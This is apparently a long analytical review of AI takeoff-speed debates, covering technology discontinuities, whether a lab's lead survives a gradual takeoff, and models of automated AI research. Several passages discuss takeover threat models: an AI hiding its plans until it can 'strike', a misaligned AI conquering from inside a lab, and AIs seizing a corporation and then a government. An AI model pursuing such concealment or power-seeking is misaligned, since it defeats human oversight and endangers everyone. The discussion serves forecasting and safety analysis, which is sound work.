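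About a third of the trends contained at least one of the ten large jumps. Because the researchers had looked for jumps, this is at most an upper bound for technology in general. On average, large jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend, so even in this selected group most progress came in other ways. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

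Most of the large jumps did not give anyone much power:

| Event | Size of the jump | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | It never filled its holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | A short message took hours instead of over a week | The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later |
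| The Paris Gun, First World War | Shells reached 25 miles up, against a previous record of about one | It carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, against 2 for earlier explosives | The United States had a monopoly for four years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | The United States first launched its own that same year |
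| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | It worked above 90 kelvin, when theory had seemed to rule out anything above about 30 | Researchers reached about 125 kelvin with similar materials by 1988 |

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a jump that mattered militarily, and even it did not give the United States control of the world. The Soviet Union had the first intercontinental missile, but its monopoly was very short. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump on a measure that customers did not care about enough. A jump on one measure is therefore much weaker than a decisive advantage.

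Grace found that features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had on average 4.6 discontinuities of any size per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Features were also jumpier than measures of how well a product did its main job. These results fit Christiano's argument that progress is smooth in whatever people are working hard to improve, although Grace left open whether more effort makes jumps rarer.

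Other results fit Yudkowsky's view. Aeroplanes got faster year by year while their range was too short to cross the Atlantic. When they could cross it in 1919, one flight beat the ships' speed record about fourfold. Steady progress in speed and range produced a sudden jump in transatlantic speed because an aeroplane needed a minimum range to cross at all. An AI that gets steadily better at running a laboratory or hiding its plans might similarly have little effect until it no longer needs people. Jumps also tended to come at the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 trends, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump.

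Whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve people expected. If warship sizes were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend. But AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* notes that a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a particular date, fits the ships so well that the naval trends contain no jumps of more than ten years. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Simple models of an intelligence explosion also produce hyperbolic curves, so one observer might call a sudden rise in AI a break with the past while another found it on trend.

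The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### Whether a market can miss a secret

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage and then discussed it with Christiano, who wrote it. They agreed that powerful inventions usually have precursors (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), but Yudkowsky denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. He gave the examples of Fermi's pile, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers' prototypes, which did not fly 80% slower than the aeroplane that worked. He argued that an AI able to hide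 95% of what it was doing would behave itself, but that one able to hide everything would strike.

He also thought Christiano's test used the wrong measure, because useful AI would have to get past regulators before it could affect world output. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up its arrival. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so that economic figures would give no warning.

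Much of the argument was about chimpanzees, whose brains are not very different from ours, yet humans have built nuclear reactors and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable. Astral Codex Ten says the evolution from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year.

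Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so there may have been easy improvements that it never made. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales would soar once someone noticed, but few companies make this mistake, and AI developers are trying hard to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that a small change had still produced an enormously more general mind, so such changes exist, and developers might stumble on one too. The comparison with evolution doesn't show how likely this is to happen before weaker AI has transformed the economy.

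The disagreement about chimpanzees rested on a disagreement about how easily people miss valuable ideas. In his reply, Christiano assumed that if an easy change would make AI ten times more useful, competing developers would already have found it. Yudkowsky thought very valuable ideas could go unnoticed. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin, lacked one of its ideas and had a tenth of its transactions. Readers of the exchange called such ideas "Thielian secrets", after the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that great companies start from something true that few other people see.

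The more laboratories are searching for a technique, the sooner a rival is likely to match the first one to find it. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance per year of finding the technique, and nothing leaks. With two rivals, the first laboratory can expect about ten years before one of them finds it too. With a hundred, it can expect about ten weeks. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, and a market that large would attract many laboratories to the search.

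Yudkowsky can answer that money brings in only researchers who already believe in the idea. He noted that a slightly worse AI may not produce the exciting result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on a bigger one. If everyone else considers an approach hopeless, its one believer has no rivals, however rich the industry is. One reader compared the possible result to a tiny studio making a hit video game with a new gimmick, but added that much of the economy, even the speculative part, does not work that way. The strength of Yudkowsky's case depends on whether the last steps to powerful AI look promising to many laboratories or to one. Once a result is public, as GPT-3's was, belief in the approach spreads quickly, and only the method remains secret.

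A laboratory that hoards its advances can also turn gradual progress into a sudden jump for everyone else. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's account observed that AlphaGo may have improved steadily inside DeepMind, although the public saw the change all at once when it beat Lee Sedol. Another reader noted that a laboratory could use AI advances internally, where no regulator slows them down. Christiano could then be right about how AI develops, and the leader's rivals could still suddenly face a large gap. The slightly worse systems he expects to come first would help those rivals only if the leader sold them, published them or failed to keep them secret.

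The conversations continued that autumn as new results came out. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky mentions a chart that struck him as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Two weeks later he cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play, and said that if the claims were true, it flatly refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Each was looking for a single result that would count against the other's view, but a jump in performance on Atari games is very different from a jump in what a company can do with AI.

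### Scoring the 2008 predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the 2008 debate, reviews the predictions that events had since tested. It compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by what happened, and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

Yudkowsky won on two points. He had dismissed Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Hanson praised, and modern language models do not need it. He had also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. The reviewer gave this little weight because both men had been very unsure about dates.

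Hanson predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky how easily AI developers could share their work. Yudkowsky had expected different AIs to store what they learned in ways other AIs couldn't read, and improvements to one program to be of little use in another. Instead, most developers settled on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. They can use what one network has learned in another, and can adapt a language model to handle images without great difficulty. Averaging the internal numbers of two image generators can produce a working mixture if both started from the same model, even if their developers trained them further in different ways. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, language and images.

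People, not the AIs themselves, did this sharing, a route that Yudkowsky had largely left out in 2008. The reviewer's evidence shows that nothing about AI design prevents an advance from spreading, but not that a leader would let its advances spread. The reviewer notes that some people worried about AI want researchers to work in secret to prevent this.

The reviewer also sided with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as intelligent as a human. But AlexNet succeeded mainly because its developers ran a much larger network on graphics chips, and between 2012 and 2020 the computing used in leading projects doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that neural networks had grown and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for.

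That result makes Yudkowsky's original story, in which a small hidden project overtakes the world, much less plausible, because such a project would need to buy or steal a vast amount of hardware. It gives less support to the idea that rivals will keep up. If computing power matters most, a company with far more of it could keep its lead even if employees took all its ideas to competitors.

### The record by 2026

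Grace had wondered whether jumps in narrow measures average out into something smooth, and measurements from 2026 look much like that. The Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has risen steadily, while scores on some single tests have jumped within months. The index is more relevant to a broad lead, because a company needs to be ahead at many things to dominate. But both kinds of measure include only models that developers let outsiders test, so neither would show a jump that a company kept to itself.

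## Whether a lead can survive a gradual takeoff, 2019 to 2021

Christiano once said he expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that advances would spread as they did then, and that coalitions would hold back any front-runner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's prediction for the sake of argument but rejected this conclusion. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would at some point be able to gain such an advantage if it chose to.

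He worried that an AI with the wrong goals might conquer the world from inside the leading project, but he did not expect a group of people to do so. If the project's AI did what its makers wanted, they might use their position for something other than conquest, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo began by asking how far ahead a country would have needed to be to take over the world in the industrial era. He used Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the whole world of 30 years earlier.

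His evidence was mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He thought one ship of a new type could often have beaten all the old ones combined. Fighter planes facing planes 30 years older would be able to keep shooting them down until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries had also repeatedly beaten large empires.

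He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years (under four months) when it is 100 times faster. He later added that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for much of earlier history, which would fit a general rule that the lead required shrinks as progress speeds up. The rule is a conjecture based on one broad comparison between two eras.

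### Getting ahead without outproducing everyone

People often told Kokotajlo that a project could pull ahead of the world only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project finds innovations, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own private innovations plus all the public ones.

Suppose nine projects each find 10 ideas a year, publish 8 and keep 2 secret, while a tenth finds 12 and publishes none. The tenth can use its own 12 and the 72 that the others published, 84 in all, while each of the others can use 74. The tenth therefore pulls 10 ideas further ahead of each of them every year, even though the nine together find more than seven times as many. Kokotajlo thought the gap would grow even faster if having more ideas helped a project find new ones.

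The lead lasts only if the hoarded ideas stay private, and he gave two reasons why they might. Leaks and spying depend on people, who would still work in ordinary companies and governments even if research ran 10 or 100 times faster. He therefore expected successful spying to become only a bit more frequent, but he was not confident, since new technology might make spying easier or harder. He also doubted that the pressure to earn money would rise as fast as the pace of research. DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company was covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year.

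He had to explain why no country had done this during the Industrial Revolution. He recalled that England had tried, passing laws to keep its machines and methods at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought an entire economy would leak much more than a single AI project, and that a country in that era had to keep its secrets for decades.

In his picture of a gradual takeoff, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on. Investors or governments fund them generously, and they use everyone's public research while publishing none of their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which requires progress to be 30 to 300 times faster than it was then. If progress is 10 to 100 times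 faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and it takes a speedup of about 60 times to reach his 30-year threshold.

### Objections to the history

A commenter on the post denied that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. Germany had small reserves of fuel and munitions at the start of the war and relied on trade, including with the Soviet Union until 1941. Tsarist Russia could not have supplied the same goods, and European industry in 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have either overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its economy within a year or two and then continued. The commenter expected the tanks to run out of petrol, and Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong and was not a historian.

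The objection resembles Hanson's doubts about self-sufficient projects, but with chips and electricity in place of fuel. The same commenter gave the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real case close to a 30-year gap, since the country's serious weapons dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The invasion ended in political defeat for the United States, which suggests that winning battles against older weapons is easier than getting what one wants from a country afterwards.

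Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the battleships. A better design did not seem to give its inventor a large advantage, because every country with suitable shipyards switched to the new type and the race started again. On this reading, a lasting lead comes from the capacity to build, which rivals cannot get from a leak. For an AI project, that capacity would largely be computing power.

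A third objection was that Kokotajlo had taken his 30 years from the largest countries, which were already a sizeable part of the world, and applied the figure to much smaller AI projects. A billion-dollar project, the size Christiano had considered in Grace's reading group, would have to double roughly seventeen times to equal the world economy. Kokotajlo agreed that the number of years should depend on a project's starting size, but he denied that income measures how close someone is to taking over. He pointed to the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled the region three years later.

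### Trade, money and coalitions

Christiano also objected in the comments that most companies use one another's private innovations all the time, by paying for them. In the example of ten projects, the nine that trade could each use all 90 of their ideas, while the hoarder could use 84. The hoarder could also buy access, but it would need money and would have given up the income from selling its own ideas.

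He thought the example of DeepMind was misleading for the same reason. AI laboratories could rely on a parent company's money in 2019 because what they made had little value to anyone else. Once they could make very valuable products, the laboratories that sold them could buy more computers and equipment and would grow much faster than those that did not.

Kokotajlo came to accept much of this. If the AI economy doubles every year, an investor who can fund the leading project at the start, and whose wealth stays the same, can afford only an eighth as large a share of the AI economy three years later. He suggested that a government could get around this by taxing the whole AI economy and giving the money to a project that keeps its results to itself. The project's budget would then grow as fast as the AI economy outside it.

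Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that an AI company could sell answers while keeping its methods private, much as Google earns money from its search engine without revealing how the ranking works. This weakens Christiano's argument from money, although customers might learn something from the answers.

Coalitions also matter in the example of ten projects. If the nine pooled all their ideas and stopped the tenth from using any of them, each of the nine would have 90 new ideas a year and the tenth would have 12. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress came largely from a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition could be treated as another project that might itself win a DSA. Christiano attributed most AI progress to computing power, energy, data and other software, and expected a coalition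 to look much like the existing world economy, with companies buying from one another.

Kokotajlo replied that a large coalition would struggle to keep its ideas from the leader, since one of its many members would leak or sell them. A single company, he argued, could guard its secrets more easily. He expected the projects to form two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. If he was right, these coalitions might stop any single project from dominating even if none of them could keep secrets well.

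### The mistake

Kokotajlo promised a better version of his argument, but while working on it he found that part of the argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), he recommended leaving his own post out of a collection of the forum's best writing from 2019. Many commenters had attacked his claim that a lead could last, but as far as he could tell none had noticed the error.

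He had confused an idea lead, which is how many more ideas the leader has than its nearest rival, with a clock-time lead, which is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. His model showed that hoarding increases the idea lead, but his claim about 3 to 0.3 years was about clock time. When everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay a year ahead.

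Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and is 100 ideas, or one year, behind the leader. Research then speeds up tenfold. Each year, both gain the same 900 public ideas, while the leader gains 100 private ideas and the rival gains 90. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year and the rival 990.

| | Just before the speed-up | Just after it | One year later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's idea lead | 100 | 100 | 110 | 200 |
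| Ideas the rival gains in a year | 100 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Leader's clock-time lead | 12 months | 1.2 months | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |

After a year, the leader is further ahead in ideas, but the rival can now cover the gap in about six weeks. To be a full year ahead at that point, the leader would need a lead of 990 ideas, so it would have had to find 980 private ideas during the year. Everyone else, including the rival, found 990 in total. So the objection Kokotajlo tried to answer in 2019 applies again: to keep its clock-time lead through the speed-up, the leader must produce about as many ideas as the rest of the world.

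The result depends on where the speed-up comes from. If every project keeps everything private, each accelerates only through its own ideas. The leader might find 1,000 ideas in the year before the rival's speed-up begins, but the rival then goes through the same stages at the same pace and stays one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from public ideas, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars at once. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

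A leader can keep its lead in calendar time through a gradual takeoff if the acceleration happens mostly inside projects, but loses most of it if the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use. Christiano's picture, in which AI improves across a whole economy, is closer to the second case. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up, and that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

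### What a lead has to be measured against

A commenter on the review asked whether winning a decisive strategic advantage should depend on the idea lead instead of the clock-time lead. Kokotajlo thought it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky" because it used clock time but assumed that the time required shrinks as progress speeds up. Under that assumption the two measures agree. For example, a thirty-year lead at 100 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year are both leads of 3,000 ideas.

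The leader in the worked example has 110 of the 3,000 ideas, up from 100 before the tenfold speed-up. At ten extra ideas a year, it would need almost three centuries to hoard the rest. It is therefore about as far from dominance as before, although the fall in its clock-time lead from twelve months to 1.3 makes its position look much weaker. The 2019 argument failed because ordinary leads of a year or so do not become decisive merely because everything goes faster.

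This count treats all ideas as equally useful. Another commenter distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from a tall one in a single important ability. A project that concentrated its 110 private ideas on one form of attack, such as breaking into computers, might get more from them than the count suggests, a possibility Sotala had raised. The commenter also expected projects that start with different strengths to pursue different abilities, so their ranking could vary by ability.

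### How long ideas stay private

The worked example divides ideas into those that are public at once and those that never leak. Most real secrets leak after a while, which gives a simpler rule. Suppose the leader makes every discovery, rivals learn of each one D months later, and research runs m times faster than before. The leader is then always ahead by its last D months of discoveries, which equals D × m months of progress at the old pace.

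With a leak delay of six months, a tenfold speed-up in research makes the lead worth five years of progress at the earlier pace. If leaks also speed up tenfold, the delay falls to 18 days and the lead is worth six months again. The lead's value therefore depends far more on the speed of leaks relative to research than on either speed alone.

| Speed of research | Leaks as slow as before | Leaks 3 times faster | Leaks speed up as much as research |
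|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 10 times faster | 5 years | 20 months | 6 months |
| 100 times faster | 50 years | about 17 years | 6 months |

Only the hundredfold case with unchanged leaks passes Kokotajlo's 30-year mark. If the leader makes only a fraction of the discoveries and the others publish theirs, its lead is that fraction of the figure in the table.

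In 2019 Kokotajlo assumed that leaks would speed up much less than research, and he still thought so after his retraction. He was unsure whether this would offset the automatic shortening of leads, but said a DSA was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past.

Kokotajlo defended the assumption again in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post by the research organisation Forethought. The post argued that laggards might keep up by copying technologies that the leader had worked hard to develop. Kokotajlo answered that if one country were progressing 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. He also expected spying to decline once AIs did the research and no human employee knew the secrets.

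The post's author agreed about spies but thought that sales and publications spread far more technology than spying does, and asked why copying should speed up less than inventing when an imitator starts with extra clues and has AI to help. The two were picturing different rivals. Kokotajlo had in mind people without comparable AI, and accepted that countries with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times faster. He expected a rival whose AI was six months behind to copy at a speed somewhere between the old one and the leader's, and thought its copies might be obsolete by the time they were finished. The post's author found it plausible that a six-month lag would be too long during a very fast intelligence explosion, but expected the rival to get equally good AI once the explosion slowed down.

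Neither side had measurements of copying speed under these conditions, but their exchange narrows the question to how good the rival's own AI is. A rival whose tools are nearly as good as the leader's can use leaked work quickly, so a small lead tends to stay small. A large lead is easier to keep because the rival's weaker tools slow its copying.

### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo still held that a short lead could be decisive during very fast progress, and that technology projects often have leads of 0.3 to 3 years. Readers had suggested possible examples of longer leads, including Google's search engine and the Xerox PARC laboratory, whose researchers had personal computers on their desks in the 1970s, before businesses or consumers could buy good ones. PARC lost its advantage when other companies began making such computers in huge numbers, which fits the retraction fairly well. One reader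 warned that a project years ahead of well-funded competitors may simply be doing something they don't yet consider worth the money.

He also kept one argument that is consistent with his corrected model. Even in a takeoff lasting several years, a single corporation might do 30% of the strategically relevant research, and he thought this would probably be enough for a DSA. He gave no calculation, but the claim can be checked with the numbers from the worked example. Suppose the world finds 1,000 relevant ideas a year after a tenfold speed-up. The corporation finds 300 and keeps them secret, and everyone else publishes the other 700. If the corporation starts 100 ideas ahead, its clock-time lead falls from a year to under two months when research speeds up, then recovers to about seven months after one year and 17 months after three.

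That is a much stronger position than the leader had with 10% of its ideas private and a rival that was also hoarding, but the corporation would need nearly ten years to reach 3,000 private ideas. After a hundredfold speed-up, it would need about one year. His judgement therefore looks reasonable near the top of Christiano's range and doubtful near the bottom. In both cases it assumes that rivals never rediscover or steal any ideas. If each idea leaked after six months, the corporation would never hold more than 1,500 private ideas at the hundredfold pace, half of what it needs.

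A country might control a larger share of research than any company. In the 2019 comments, Christiano had written that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that a smaller project could do the same. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought it should be called a coalition of states. He asked why, if the largest project had only a small share and size mattered that much, the market had failed to put more money into a single project.

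Christiano's concession surprised Kokotajlo when he reread it, and he wondered whether they had been talking past each other. He was imagining a corporation that gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than by war, usually after AIs it had built or bought had taken control of the corporation. By 2021 he was thinking less about decisive strategic advantage than about points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. A company that takes over a government acquires its resources without having to outgrow it, so the calculations about idea leads don't set a minimum size for such a company.

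## Whether automated AI research widens a lead, 2023 to 2026

In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a leader keeps its head start through a takeoff only if most of the speed-up happens inside projects rather than through ideas that everyone can use. Automated AI research could have that effect, because a laboratory can build its next AI faster with the help of a current one that it need not sell or describe to anyone. Since 2023, economists and forecasters have replaced much of the verbal argument about this feedback loop with growth models, and in 2026 outside researchers went into one company to measure how much the loop was speeding it up.

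### From computing power to software

Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) treated AI ability as rising continuously with the computing power used in training and with better algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, it speeds up work on both software and chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

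If the share of jobs AI can do rises steadily over those three years, a rival one year behind will have AI that can do about 73% of jobs when the leader's AI can do all of them. By the time the rival reaches 100%, the leader may already have superhuman AI. A lead of ordinary length could therefore still matter in a gradual takeoff of this kind.

Later work concentrated on software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives speed as one reason. A laboratory can use a better AI in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Software gains are also easier to keep from competitors, because a better training method can stay with the laboratory that found it, while a chipmaker normally sells to several AI companies.

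Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software explosion in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They imagined AI systems that handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to training the next model, and argued that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns, depending on a single ratio.

### The returns threshold

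Let S be the efficiency of a laboratory's software, so that doubling S gives the same results from half the computing power. Let R be its research effort. A standard model from growth economics then gives

*growth rate of S = R^λ · S^(−β)*

The exponent λ measures how much faster improvements come when more researchers work at the same time. It is often below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If people do all the research, growth stays steady only if the laboratory keeps adding researchers, and each doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of efficiency. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r.

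Now suppose AI does the research. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

*growth rate of S = S^(λ−β)*

Growth speeds up if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and growth is about 7% faster after every doubling. With the same λ and β = 0.75, r is 0.8, and growth is about 10% slower after every doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model to fill the gap in Good's argument.

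The next table assumes λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes four months. The last column compares the leader, when it completes its tenth doubling, with a rival that follows the same path three months later.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Leader's efficiency ÷ rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 5.6 years | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 |
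| 1.2 | 2 months | 2.5 years | 2.6 |
| 2 | 19 days | 1.6 years | 12 |

In practice, the speed of progress changes gradually around the threshold. In this example, software improves a thousandfold within six years if r is just below the threshold, and in two and a half years if r is just above it. The value of r has its largest effect on the rival's final position.

Nobody can observe r directly, but on a steady path it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues took both to be a tripling each year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the threshold. They also list other published estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Dividing each by the same tripling of effort gives a wide range:

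| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the figure they used | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole process, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The effort figure is uncertain too. If research effort only doubled each year, every value in the table would be about 1.6 times as high. If it has recently grown much faster than it used to, the true values are lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses software research in general as the closest available proxy. It concludes that the returns may be high enough for runaway growth but that the evidence is not conclusive. That still seems right, since there are estimates both above and below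 1.

### What acceleration does to a lead

The effect on a lead is easiest to see on a simple explosive curve, S = 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and S becomes infinite at t = T. Each doubling of S takes half as long as the one before, as in the explosive version of Good's loop. A rival follows the same curve three months later.

| Time left before T | Leader's software | Rival's software | Ratio |
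|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 week | 52 | 3.7 | 14 |

The rival is always three months behind, just as Kokotajlo's second car stayed three seconds behind the first. But those three months give the leader a quarter more ability than the rival at the start and fourteen times as much near the end.

Real software can't improve without limit, so suppose growth stops when the leader has a week left on the curve, at S = 52. The rival is then 14 times behind and reaches the same ceiling three months later. The ratio falls to about 10 after a month, about 5 after two months, and 2 a week before the rival arrives. The leader's advantage therefore lasts as long as its lead in calendar time. For that advantage to be decisive, the leader would have to do something within those three months that the rival could not undo by catching up.

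Growth could also stall partway. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because they think AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If training has two necessary processes with equal costs and AI speeds up only one, Amdahl's law limits a leader's gain from such a spurt to a factor of two, and a rival that went through it later would gain as much.

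In these examples the rival has as many computers as the leader, but with more it could run more AI researchers. On the same curve, with research speed proportional to computing power, a rival whose advantage in computing power equals the leader's advantage in software reaches the end at the same time. A year before T, it needs only 25% more computers than the leader. With three months left it needs twice as many, and with a week left 14 times as many. A richer company or a government could therefore close a small gap by buying more computers early in the process, but only if it recognised the need by then.

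The same arithmetic helps a leader that has more computers. If two laboratories start level and one has half the computing power, its software is only twice as good when the other finishes a year later. The lead therefore depends on money as well as secrecy. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI already brings AI companies revenue, which pays for more chips. A leader that keeps its best system to itself gives up some of that revenue, as Christiano argued in 2019. But Cunningham and colleagues also observe that laboratories finance their spending largely from outside investment, so a company with patient investors might not have to sell much.

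### Whether experiments need more computers

The threshold calculation assumes that research needs only AI researchers, but it also needs experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the rest to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

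Suppose research effort combines AI labour and experiments, with a weight α on labour:

*R = (AI labour)^α · (experiments)^(1−α)*

If better software multiplies the labour but the number of experiments stays fixed, R rises only in proportion to S^α. The growth rate becomes S^(αλ−β), and r has to exceed 1/α for growth to accelerate. According to another estimate in the same paper, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share is used as α, r would have to exceed 3, which is above every estimate in the earlier table.

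If AI labour cannot replace experiments at all, the limit is even stricter. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would progress no faster than one with a hundred thousand if each laboratory could run only a thousand experiments a day and both had more ideas than they could test. Automation would then stop widening the lead, and the laboratory with more computers would move faster.

People who expect a software explosion reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs. If every gain in efficiency also let a laboratory run proportionally more experiments on the same machines, both terms would rise with S and the threshold would go back to r = 1. If half of each gain carried over (in proportional terms), the threshold with α at a third would be 1.5. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether a useful experiment needs less computing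 as software improves, or has to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing, using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

A separate objection is that some algorithmic gains may be useless without bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms had improved faster at large scale than at small scale (the 2.5 and 1.5 in the earlier table). Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the objection with an extreme formula in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, so under this formula an AI that discovered much better algorithms overnight would need more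 training compute to benefit fully from them.

They answer that developers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A laboratory with plenty of AI researchers and no new chips would have a reason to look. No laboratory has been in that position, so the historical record can't show what it would find.

OpenAI's use of its computing power is indirect evidence of how much AI labour is worth compared with experiments. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's update on the period to October, reports researchers' answers to more direct questions. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate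 question about headcount, the median answer was 40%.

These are stated preferences, but they suggest that a team with the agents and 70% of its computers would do about as well as a team with all its computers and no agents. A rival without comparable agents could then make up the difference with about 43% more computing power. The agents therefore give a real advantage, but one that a rival could close by buying more computing power.

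### How strong the loop was

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop was already self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI ability to better algorithms.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the index, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. With r at 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency on schedule, which is about 15% more research productivity per point.

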